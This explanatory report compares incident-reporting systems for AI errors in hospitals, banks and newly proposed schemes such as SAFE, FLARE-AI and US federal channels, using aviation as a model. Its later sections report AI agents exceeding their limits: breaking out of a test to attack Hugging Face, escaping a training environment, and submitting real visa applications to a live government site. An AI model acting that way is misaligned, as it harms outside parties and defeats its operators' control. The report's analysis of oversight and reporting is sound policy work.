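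This is sensible and would cost a hospital little. Its main weakness is that it sends AI errors into channels that already lose them. If the tool is a scribe, the FDA's channel doesn't apply, and the internal system and the PSO would still record the nifedipine error as a medication error. The guidance suggests that organizations consider updating the kinds of incidents they track, but it doesn't specify what a report should contain, such as the software version or the original draft.

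The Joint Commission and CHAI also don't choose one place to send reports. They mention PSOs, the Joint Commission's own process for serious events and a registry CHAI was planning, and ECRI has since opened its network to reports about AI. So an individual PSO may receive only two reports about a fault that 40 hospitals have seen. Aviation avoided this by having one national system, and even the reports pilots file with their airlines usually reach NASA. Hospitals could get some of the same benefit if these organizations agreed on a common form and exchanged de-identified reports.

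The Joint Commission and CHAI justify voluntary reporting partly as a way to avoid regulation that might slow innovation. That suits the technology companies in CHAI, but the idea still deserves consideration because the most successful reporting system in aviation is also voluntary. However, the FAA offers pilots a waiver of penalties in return for reporting, and neither the Joint Commission nor CHAI has a comparable penalty to waive. The Joint Commission has since created a voluntary certification in responsible AI use for hospitals and health systems, as 24x7 reported. It could require a working channel for AI reports for certification, and perhaps eventually for accreditation, which hospitals can less easily do without.

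### Which AI errors reach the record

Healthcare's incident systems reliably capture and label only a narrow group of AI errors, mainly conspicuous failures of regulated devices whose manufacturers take their reporting duty seriously. Hospital systems also capture cases in which staff knew they were using AI and could see what it had done, including many in which it helped. The FDA's database has separate entries for each product, but even there it is often impossible to tell from a report about an AI device whether the AI was at fault.

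A second group of AI errors is recorded as something else, such as a misread scan, a documentation mistake or a wrong drug. Nobody knows how large this group is. Ratwani and his colleagues could not classify 34.5% of the reports they reviewed, even though they knew the devices involved contained AI. Someone reading reports in a hospital's own system often doesn't know even that. These errors are the easiest to recover because the reports already exist. A reviewer with a list of the hospital's AI tools could check last year's medication and documentation errors for any that began with an AI draft.

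Unrecorded errors are almost certainly the largest group. They include most of the wrong outputs that users correct in a few seconds, nearly all omissions, and wrong advice that users accept without consequences. Hospitals failed to capture about half of the injuries that the federal inspector general asked them about, so they probably capture only a small fraction of AI errors that hurt no one. A hospital whose system shows no AI events for the year should therefore check a sample of notes and scans, and should not present the zero to its board as evidence that the tools are safe.

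## Whether financial incident systems capture AI errors

Banks report their own failures to regulators through several channels, most of which predate generative AI. A hypothetical case shows how those channels would treat an AI error that caused no loss.

Monitoring software at a large American bank flags a restaurant's account after a run of cash deposits, and an analyst must decide whether the pattern is suspicious. A generative AI tool summarizes three months of transactions for her but leaves out a $45,000 transfer to a company abroad. The deposits look like ordinary revenue, so she closes the alert. The next day, a colleague working on a related account sees the transfer and reopens the alert. The bank investigates and sends the Treasury a suspicious activity report, the confidential notice that US banks must file when they suspect money laundering. The bank meets the deadline, which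 is normally 30 days after it detects grounds for suspicion.

The bank has lost no money and broken no rule. The omission stayed a near miss only because the colleague had another reason to look at the account. The table lists the main channels that could have picked it up.

| Channel | What it counts | When an event qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Basel operational-risk data | Losses | The bank loses at least €20,000 after recoveries |
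| Model risk management | Model failures | Testing or monitoring shows that a model performs badly |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Outages, corrupted data, cyberattacks | A system failure harms data or services; supervisors hear of the major ones |
| UK conduct reports | Misconduct | The employer disciplines someone |
| US securities filings | Matters that affect investors | A reasonable investor would consider it important |

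### Operational-risk losses under the Basel rules

Banks hold capital, which is shareholders' money, to absorb losses from bad loans and operational losses, which come from failed processes, people and systems. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes the international standard, which each country adopts with changes. Under the committee's *Standardised approach*, a bank collects ten years of data on operational losses. The data include events with a net loss of at least €20,000, and national supervisors may raise that minimum to €100,000 when larger banks calculate their average losses.

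The closed alert took perhaps an hour of two people's time. A lower threshold would not help much, because the standard measures an event by what the bank lost. Even a large mistake can fall below the threshold. If an AI agent sent €1 million to the wrong account and the bank recovered all of it, the net loss would be zero. When a contractor pays for an error in outsourced work, the Basel Committee does not count that payment as the bank's loss either.

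The capital formula gives banks a mild reason to want few entries. It multiplies a figure based on the bank's size, the business indicator component (BIC), by a number that depends on past losses:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

LC is 15 times the bank's average annual loss over the ten years. When LC equals BIC, the multiplier is 1. For a bank at that point, one more loss of €20,000 raises the annual average by €2,000 and LC by €30,000. This adds about €8,800 to the capital the bank must hold while the loss stays in the ten-year window, a trivial sum for a large bank. A near miss adds nothing to LC, so recording one neither raises nor lowers the bank's required capital.

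The European Union has set the multiplier to 1, so past losses have no effect on capital, according to *Basel IV finalisation lessons from CRR3's first year in Europe* by ORX, an association through which banks compare operational losses. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA, still requires banks above a certain size to keep the ten-year record. Soon they will have to report each loss above the threshold separately instead of in totals, with a first deadline of December 31, 2027, according to BDO's *EBA simplification package new OpRisk reporting rules*. In the United States, ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* describes a 2024 proposal that would also have dropped loss history from the calculation, while requiring banks to describe the events behind losses above $20,000. Descriptions of individual events would make AI's part in a loss easier to find, if the bank had noticed that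 AI was involved.

Financial incident systems often won't show that AI contributed to a loss. If a bank closed an alert because of a faulty AI summary and later paid a penalty, it would probably record the loss under "Failed mandatory reporting obligation", one of the Basel event types. The list also includes "Model errors" and "Model / system misoperation", but the bank would need to know that the summary was at fault to choose one of those. Climate risk poses a similar problem, because a power cut or a lawsuit may have a climate-related cause that its category doesn't show. The Basel Committee suggests that banks could flag such losses. They could do the same for AI, though this would still cover only losses.

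Many banks keep near misses in their own records. The Basel Committee's separate principles on managing operational risk, revised in 2021, describe event records that typically include them. But each bank decides what to record, and in this case the most likely place is the compliance department's quality log. Many banks have a second team re-read a sample of closed alerts. If the AI tool drops a transaction from one summary in 200, a bank that closes 10,000 alerts a month would have 50 flawed summaries. A team that re-read 5% of the alerts would find two or three, and would probably record each as a different analyst's mistake.

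### Model risk management after SR 11-7

For 15 years, American banks managed the risk of relying on bad models under guidance from April 2011, known by its Federal Reserve letter number, SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it. The new guidance appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

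The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. They also exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving".

The guidance may therefore cover the monitoring software, but it does not cover the AI tool that wrote the summary. The software counts as a model if it scores accounts statistically, but not if it simply flags every run of deposits above a set amount. If it is a model, the bank should test it and compare its results with actual outcomes. The OCC also withdrew a 2021 statement on model risk in anti-money-laundering systems, so banks now have less guidance on the process where this error occurred.

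Banks have some freedom even where the guidance applies. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticize a bank for departing from it. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has asked whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026). American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers have to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves. In April the agencies announced plans to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

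A bank can still choose to manage its generative tools as models. This would be the best channel for finding the fault, because it examines a tool's results over many cases and doesn't require anyone to lose money first. A validation team could run the summarizer on 500 accounts whose transactions it already knew and count the omissions. But the team would test samples on a schedule, so it would learn of one analyst's bad summary only if the bank asked users to send in examples, and the analyst in this case did not know hers was bad.

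### Technology failures under the EU's resilience act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers technology failures at banks, insurers and other financial firms. It defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of network and information systems and harms either the firm's services or the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of its data. Firms must record all such incidents and report the major ones. They classify incidents based on criteria such as how many clients are affected, how long the incident lasts and whether it costs more than €100,000. They must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

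The AI summary's omission of the transfer probably doesn't meet the basic definition of an incident. The tool was running, nobody had broken in, and the transfer was in the bank's records. The summary misread sound data, though someone could argue that a summary without the transfer lacks integrity. The act would plainly have applied if the tool had crashed across the whole bank for a day, even though analysts might have made fewer mistakes that day by reading the accounts themselves.

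One provision resembles near-miss reporting. A firm may voluntarily tell its supervisor about a significant cyber threat, even if the threat has not yet caused an incident. European lawmakers thus accepted the case for collecting reports of harmless events when attackers are involved, but did not extend it to mistakes that software makes without an attacker.

### Conduct reports about individuals

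Supervisors also collect reports about individual staff. In the UK, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes senior managers at banks personally responsible for defined areas of the business and applies conduct rules to most staff, including a duty to act with due skill, care and diligence. A bank must notify the regulator when it gives someone a formal written warning, suspends or dismisses them, or cuts their pay for breaking these rules.

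If the analyst worked in London, the regulator would hear about the alert she closed only if her bank had punished her for it, and the bank's report would attribute the event to her lack of care. A bank that followed just culture would ask why the summary had seemed complete, perhaps coach her, and have nothing to file. Through this channel, the regulator therefore learns of errors mainly from employers that have already decided the person was the cause.

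### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Banks and brokers missed warnings of this kind long before generative AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described one example in a 2013 order against Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares in 2012. Knight had updated the software that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician did not copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function, and the update reused the setting that switched it on.

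From about 8 a.m. on August 1, 2012, Knight's systems sent a group of its staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the order router and described an error. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, the server began sending millions of orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million.

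At 9:29 Knight's error had cost nothing, so a system that counted losses would have had nothing to record. An hour later it had caused one of the best-known operational losses in share trading. A confidential reporting scheme could hardly have helped in 90 minutes. Knight needed someone whose job included reading those messages and who had the authority to stop the server. The AI case is harder, because a summarizer that leaves out a transfer does not generate an error message.

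### What bank staff risk by reporting

Pilots report to NASA, which cannot punish them, but banks report to authorities that can fine them and bar individuals from the industry. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority expects firms to tell it anything of which it would reasonably expect notice, so a compliance manager who collects 50 examples of flawed AI summaries may have created a record that the bank must give the regulator. Regulators often give credit for voluntary disclosure when they set a penalty, but they decide how much after the fact, whereas pilots can read the conditions of their penalty waiver before filing.

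Personal liability can also make managers wary of written reports. In 2020 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) fined a former chief operational risk officer of U.S. Bank $450,000 over failures in the bank's monitoring, where managers had capped the number of alerts to match staffing. The weakness had lasted for years, and an analyst who closes one alert in good faith faces no comparable risk. But a manager who reads reports of an AI tool's omissions and has no budget to replace it may wonder how those reports will look later. Britain's regime can have the same effect. A senior manager who is personally responsible for money-laundering controls has good reason to find out whether the AI summaries are reliable, but may prefer that nobody write down the answer until someone has fixed the tool.

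The United States also pays people to report others. Under the SEC's whistleblower program and a similar one at FinCEN for money laundering, a person whose information leads to sanctions above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. These awards help expose what a firm is hiding, which a voluntary scheme for honest mistakes is unlikely to do. They don't cover near misses, because without a violation there is no penalty to share. They may also make people less open with colleagues, though this is hard to measure. An analyst who notices a pattern of bad summaries, for example, might not mention it for fear that a colleague will take it to a lawyer.

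Finance has one large confidential reporting system. Banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN. The law shields a bank from civil liability for filing a report and forbids it to tell the customer, a protection about as strong as the privilege for hospitals' safety reports. But these reports are about customers, so the report on the restaurant will describe the transfer abroad, and its author has no reason to mention that an AI summary missed it.

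### Loss exchanges and threat sharing

Financial firms also share information with one another. ORX pools anonymized loss data from its members and, like the Basel rules, sets a €20,000 minimum for the losses it includes. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms exchange information about cyberattacks, lets members share warnings anonymously. Both give firms a way to warn other companies, which United Airlines lacked in 1974.

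Both exchanges collect reports from firms about losses and attackers, whereas the aviation system collects reports from individuals about their own mistakes. Finance has no well-known scheme in which an analyst could report a harmless error to a neutral body, have her identifying details returned and later read what others had reported. The existing exchanges would be a sensible place to start, since their members already trust them and they have a method for removing names. If 40 banks used the same AI summarizer, an exchange that accepted near misses from their quality logs could show them that they shared a fault.

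### What investors learn about AI incidents

Securities filings are the only public channel among these, so researchers have been able to compare them with known AI incidents. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws on news reports. They matched 307 of these to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

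| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence of it, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

An investor could therefore identify 7 of the 307 incidents, or 2.3%. Chincholikar and Chawla call the other 300 the disclosure shadow. All seven came from Zillow, General Motors, Meta and Tesla, and they tended to involve large charges and formal legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that bought and sold homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. Only 84 of the 278 passages of general language matched both the technology and the harm involved.

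The count seems reliable. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found nothing that their search had missed. The category of legal consequences is less reliable, because a second coder put none of its three cases there, but reclassifying them would at most reduce the total from seven to five. Seven cases are too few to show whether more serious incidents are more likely to reach investors.

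These figures measure disclosure to investors, not reporting inside a company. Filings are meant to tell shareholders what a reasonable investor would consider important, so a company could log, investigate and fix every AI error and properly mention none of them. Chincholikar and Chawla say that their findings do not imply that anyone broke the law. The study also provides little evidence about banks, since the ten companies with the most incidents account for 288 of the 307 and none of them is a bank. And because the database depends on press coverage, an alert that a colleague reopened the next morning would not have entered the sample.

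A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), addressed the easier question of whether companies had disclosed the type of risk involved. It matched 1,901 incidents with filings from before and after each one. The researchers used language models to sort the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk and checked samples against a human coder. For half the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the event or in its next filing. Coverage was 67% for system failures, such as errors and security breaches, and 2% for harms to society, such as damage to the news media. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, close to the smaller study's result.

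Since 2023, the SEC has required listed companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that the SEC define material AI incidents too, with examples such as systematic model failures and errors that require a company to compensate or correct many customers. Disclosure may help, since Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding that fewer US miners were hurt once mining companies had to tell investors about their safety records. Such a definition would cover a summarizer that had failed for months across a whole bank, but would rightly exclude the single missing transfer, which investors don't need to know about.

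### What supervisors said in 2025 and 2026

Supervisors have mostly asked banks how they use AI, without requiring them to report its errors. In 2025 US regulators told Congress's audit office that they were assessing AI risks in financial services, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By June 2026, examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending, customer checks and sanctions screening, and to say whether they could shut a system off. The article relies on unnamed sources, who said the agencies were using existing frameworks and were not writing new rules.

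In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). By October, federal regulators were asking whether banks could track and audit AI agents' decisions. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans (Khaleej Times, 2026, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*). These questions concern attacks and runaway agents far more than wrong advice that a person accepted.

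The most detailed statement is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners published on November 4. It covers the generative and agentic AI systems that the April guidance left out. Examiners may look at how a bank would detect and contain an AI failure, preserve records, and remedy harm to customers. They may also ask whether vendors must notify the bank of AI incidents, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

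Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) warns that errors in using AI to decide money-laundering alerts may breach the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. The law firm adds that banks may need records of approvals and interventions to show that human oversight works. In the invented case, the colleague's decision to reopen the alert is such a record. An examiner who asked for every reopened alert in which the analyst had used an AI summary could find the pattern that the quality log did not show.

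The bank would need to have recorded which alerts those were. The OCC does not expect banks to treat AI as a separate risk category, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). This spares banks a duplicate bureaucracy but makes it easier to record an AI omission as the analyst's error. The National Law Review article advises banks to write a policy for reporting AI incidents internally, including harmful or anomalous outputs. That is a law firm's advice, not the OCC's, but a bank that followed it would have an obvious place to report the missing transfer.

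The FDIC has also asked for comments on how it examines banks' technology, including how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of a new tool from properly controlled experimentation, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Employers practicing just culture face much the same question about an employee. If the FDIC promised not to use a volunteered near miss as evidence against the bank, as the FAA does for pilots, a bank that found its summarizer dropping transactions would have less reason not to report it.

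## Confidential reporting schemes built for AI

Hospitals and banks designed their incident systems before the current AI tools arrived, and those systems either miss many AI errors or file them under another name. Researchers, companies and governments have therefore begun to design reporting schemes for AI. Several of these schemes cite NASA's aviation system as a model but copy only parts of it. Most of the recent work responds to AI agents that broke into other organizations' computers, which is a very different problem from a doctor deleting a wrong drug.

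### From news stories to reporting hubs

The first collections of AI incidents relied on journalists. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers stories of AI harm from reputable news media. The AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions these collections use. The AI Incident Database accepts a "near harm event", while the OECD counts only events that led to harm.

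Sidhu and colleagues conclude that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so even companies that monitor their own software closely depend on people to report problems.

Kris Shrishak, a technologist at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that AI should copy aviation, with near misses reported before they turned into accidents. Two American proposals followed in 2025. Dixon and Frase set out what a mandatory report should contain, including the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data and the people affected, and they counted near misses as incidents. The White House's AI Action Plan called for a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, through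 which critical industries would share information about AI security threats. The center would have had companies as members and resembled the exchange that banks already use to share information about cyberattacks.

Wei and Heim's paper on incident reporting, available from the research institute RAND, is the most systematic of these early efforts. It describes reporting systems along seven dimensions: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, how far a risk must have materialized, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. Wei and Heim compared nine cases from safety-critical industries and did not recommend any one design.

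### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and other developers then disclosed similar breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

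California already had a law, SB 53, that requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But state officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from a research institute. The law covers four kinds of event:

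1. Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

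A plain reading of the list suggests that the breach fell outside it because nobody died or was hurt and the damage was far from a catastrophe. Only the fourth category can apply before any harm occurs, and it covers an agent that attacks another company only if the agent also deceived its own developer and raised the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition, so the breach would probably not have counted there either.

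In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities. GovAI objects that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to events during training, testing and internal use, where several of the 2026 breakouts began. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must keep, and better ways to trace an agent to its developer.

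An attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, shows why it matters to be able to trace an AI agent to whoever sent it. The attack involved hundreds of packages and forced RubyGems to pause new registrations in May 2026. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, recounts that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained the letters "oai". OpenAI has said it is investigating. Outsiders will miss many cases if they have to infer who sent an agent from the names of its files.

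### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On August 4, 2026, less than three weeks after Hugging Face contained the attack, the company and several others published a draft for an industry reporting system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat among the other contributors. All belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations.

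The alliance invites AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, operators of critical infrastructure and independent researchers to take part. Governments could join only as "non-controlling observers". Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* reports that members would have to disclose any incident in which an AI system:

- accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorization;
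- breaches confidential information; or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized.

They would also report certain near misses. In a reader comment on Accascina's CircleID article, Justin Philip Flores describes an event that such a category should catch. Alibaba was training an AI agent called ROME when a cloud firewall caught it escaping its environment. The team at first took this for an ordinary security problem, and traced it to their own agent only by matching the firewall's timestamps with the training records. They mentioned it as an anecdote in a much longer paper, and the press did not report it for months.

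Members would have to preserve the prompts the agent received, the trace of its steps, its calls to other software, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. An investigator could reconstruct far more from this than from a typical hospital report about an AI scribe. The draft also sets a timetable:

| When | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the organizations affected |
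| Within four business days | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report |
| Within 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| Within 90 days | Provides an update on what it has fixed |

The duty to report applies regardless of intent. A company would have to report a breach even if its agent mistook the target for a simulation, though that mistake might help explain what happened.

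SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend shared controls. The Linux Foundation says they might also publish reusable tests, rules for detecting attacks, and model configurations. It wants SAFE to be neutral, with no vendor or part of the industry controlling its findings.

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's reporting system, and compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison mixes up two institutions, because NASA's analysts have only the pilot's account, while the National Transportation Safety Board examines flight recorders after accidents. SAFE would combine confidential reports with evidence detailed enough for an accident investigation. Its conclusions would be more reliable, but a company would hand over a record that could prove its own negligence.

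The draft offers no formal safe harbor, a legal rule that would shield a company from some liability if it disclosed an incident. The alliance is relying instead on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing threat intelligence. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But companies that share threat intelligence usually describe what an attacker did to them, while under SAFE they would often have to describe what their own agent did to someone else. Agreeing to do that in principle is easier than filing the first report.

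In August the alliance was still collecting comments through the Linux Foundation, and SAFE existed only as a proposal. Accascina, the pilot who reported his airspace mistake to NASA, sent his criticisms through CircleID. He thinks the draft lacks an equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial stake. He also worries that the lessons could stay among members while programmers elsewhere repeat mistakes the members already understand. He would keep reports confidential and make lessons public by default, with narrow, documented and time-limited exceptions. Under his plan, the company involved could correct errors and flag dangers but would not be the only judge of what is safe to publish.

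He draws a parallel with the internet's system of names and addresses. The US government proposed private-sector management in 1998, but international legitimacy lagged until 2016. He proposes giving bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations a say in SAFE's categories before the pilot phase fixes them, but no veto and no access to confidential reports.

### FLARE-AI and the problem of many recipients

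A fault in one AI system often affects others, because many products share a model or respond to the same kinds of input. Someone who finds such a fault might need to tell a dozen organizations, each with its own form. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that this could take a day or more. They surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that the forms, categories and rules on anonymity varied widely, and that even experienced researchers often did not know where to send a report.

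Their answer is FLARE-AI, an open-source website they released on July 1, 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face breach. Anyone can use it to report a problem with a general-purpose AI system such as ChatGPT or Gemini. The first questions sort the report, so the person filing it doesn't need to know whether the problem counts as a vulnerability or an incident. Only six fields are required, with up to 30 available for more detail. Because possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime, the site asks about it at the start and directs people to the proper authorities without accepting the material.

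At the end, the site suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers, which may include the developers concerned, security coordinators such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and public databases such as the AI Incident Database. The reporter chooses among these recipients and downloads the report in a machine-readable format.

The routing is still mostly a demonstration. Only a few organizations have agreed to receive reports directly, and for the rest the site produces a list of recipients and a file. Zhu and colleagues developed the site with 49 experts from 32 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face. Their involvement improves the chance that the larger companies will connect to it, but helping design a form does not commit a company to act on the reports it receives.

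FLARE-AI would suit the fault that 40 hospitals each see once, if they all used it and somebody compared their reports. But its designers mainly had in mind independent researchers who test AI systems for flaws and can often reproduce a fault. A doctor usually can't make her AI scribe repeat a mistake, and she may not know which company's model it runs on.

### What Washington asked for in October and November 2026

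In the autumn, the US government was undecided about whether to threaten AI companies or reassure them. On September 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to make AI's creators liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). On October 1, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill under which companies that build or run AI agents could face civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something.

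Then Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's live website. The model was meant to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the response from the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, which said developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated" and assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to build a reporting system for AI developers. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on October 15, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day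 clock* (Stan, 2026). The warning therefore rested on existing law, which fits the embrace of legal liability that Eastland (2026) attributes to the administration in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

The next day CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary practices for developers that train and test advanced agents. Their guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator had set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. Events in which an attacker tricked the agent into acting fall outside this definition. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The guidance opens channels for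 sharing both kinds of event with the three agencies.

Under these definitions, the Hugging Face breach would very probably have been a control incident, although it fell below California's threshold. Hospitals and airlines would call the visa applications near misses because they did no known harm, but they seem to be full incidents under the federal definition because the agent had already crossed its limits. Comparisons between federal and aviation counts need to account for this difference.

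Faster reporting also depends on faster detection. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. A reporting deadline that began at detection would have shortened the delay by a few days at most.

On November 12 the task force discussed ways for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report cyberattacks and weaknesses "without fear of legal consequences", CNA reported. Michael also described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. A statement the next day encouraged regulators to be lenient for at least 12 months with organizations hit by AI-powered attacks. The task force reasoned that strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect" on reporting (Uren, 2026, *Phew! Some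 Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*).

Accounts differ on who would benefit from the limits on liability. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic summary of Bloomberg's reporting, relies on an unnamed official. It presents the limits as an incentive for AI companies to report serious incidents, and as a reversal of October's warnings. The statement that Uren quotes is better evidence, and it concerns victims. If the limits apply only to victims, a regulator might be lenient with Hugging Face, which was hacked, but OpenAI could not expect the same, because it sent the agents.

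The narrower version is still useful because the victim sometimes knows first. But it is weak, because the task force can only encourage agencies, and a regulator's leniency would not by itself stop private lawsuits. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share cyber threat information was due to expire in December, according to CNA.

### How the schemes compare with aviation's

The table sets the schemes beside NASA's system. The federal row covers the channels in the October practices and the system Michael is building.

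| Scheme | Neutral receiver | Benefit to the reporter | Secrecy | Near misses | Public lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | Yes, a public agency that cannot punish | Waiver of some penalties | NASA returns the name and destroys the original | Yes, its main purpose | Database and newsletter |
| SAFE (draft) | Intended, but run by the industry | No legal protection | Confidential first report, with a public one possible within 30 days | Certain ones | Recommendations, with some possibly for members only |
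| FLARE-AI | No single receiver; the reporter chooses | Saves time; no immunity | Depends on each recipient | Yes, and flaws that have caused no event | Through public databases, if the reporter selects them |
| US federal channels | Government agencies, alongside a task force with enforcement officials | None settled for AI developers | Not settled | Yes, near misses involving loss of control | Not settled |

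None of the new schemes protects reporters nearly as well as aviation does. The federal channels define a near miss most clearly but are the least neutral. NIST does not regulate AI companies, but one of the task force's leaders is Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. The FAA's 1975 reporting program had the same weakness.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by a Chinese-led group with international contributors, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 31, 2026. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

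### Whether companies should get immunity

Flores, the reader who described the ROME case, asked Accascina how lawmakers could offer AI providers the limited immunity that pilots get. Pilots have reason to file reports because air traffic controllers can see many violations anyway. An AI company may be the only one that knows what its agents did, so an oversight body that depends on voluntary reports has little leverage. Accascina conceded the point in CircleID but replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. That supports having SAFE but doesn't settle whether companies should get immunity.

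Another reason to treat a company differently from a pilot is that a company can save money by taking risks, while a pilot gains nothing from mishearing a controller. The prospect of a fine or lawsuit helps make it worthwhile for a company to spend money on containing its agents. If reporting an incident removed that prospect, the company could spend less and report whatever went wrong. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the US privacy group EPIC, makes a related objection to a Senate bill that would limit technology firms' liability and states' power to act against them. It argues that the bill would make a bad problem worse as AI exposes more and more security weaknesses.

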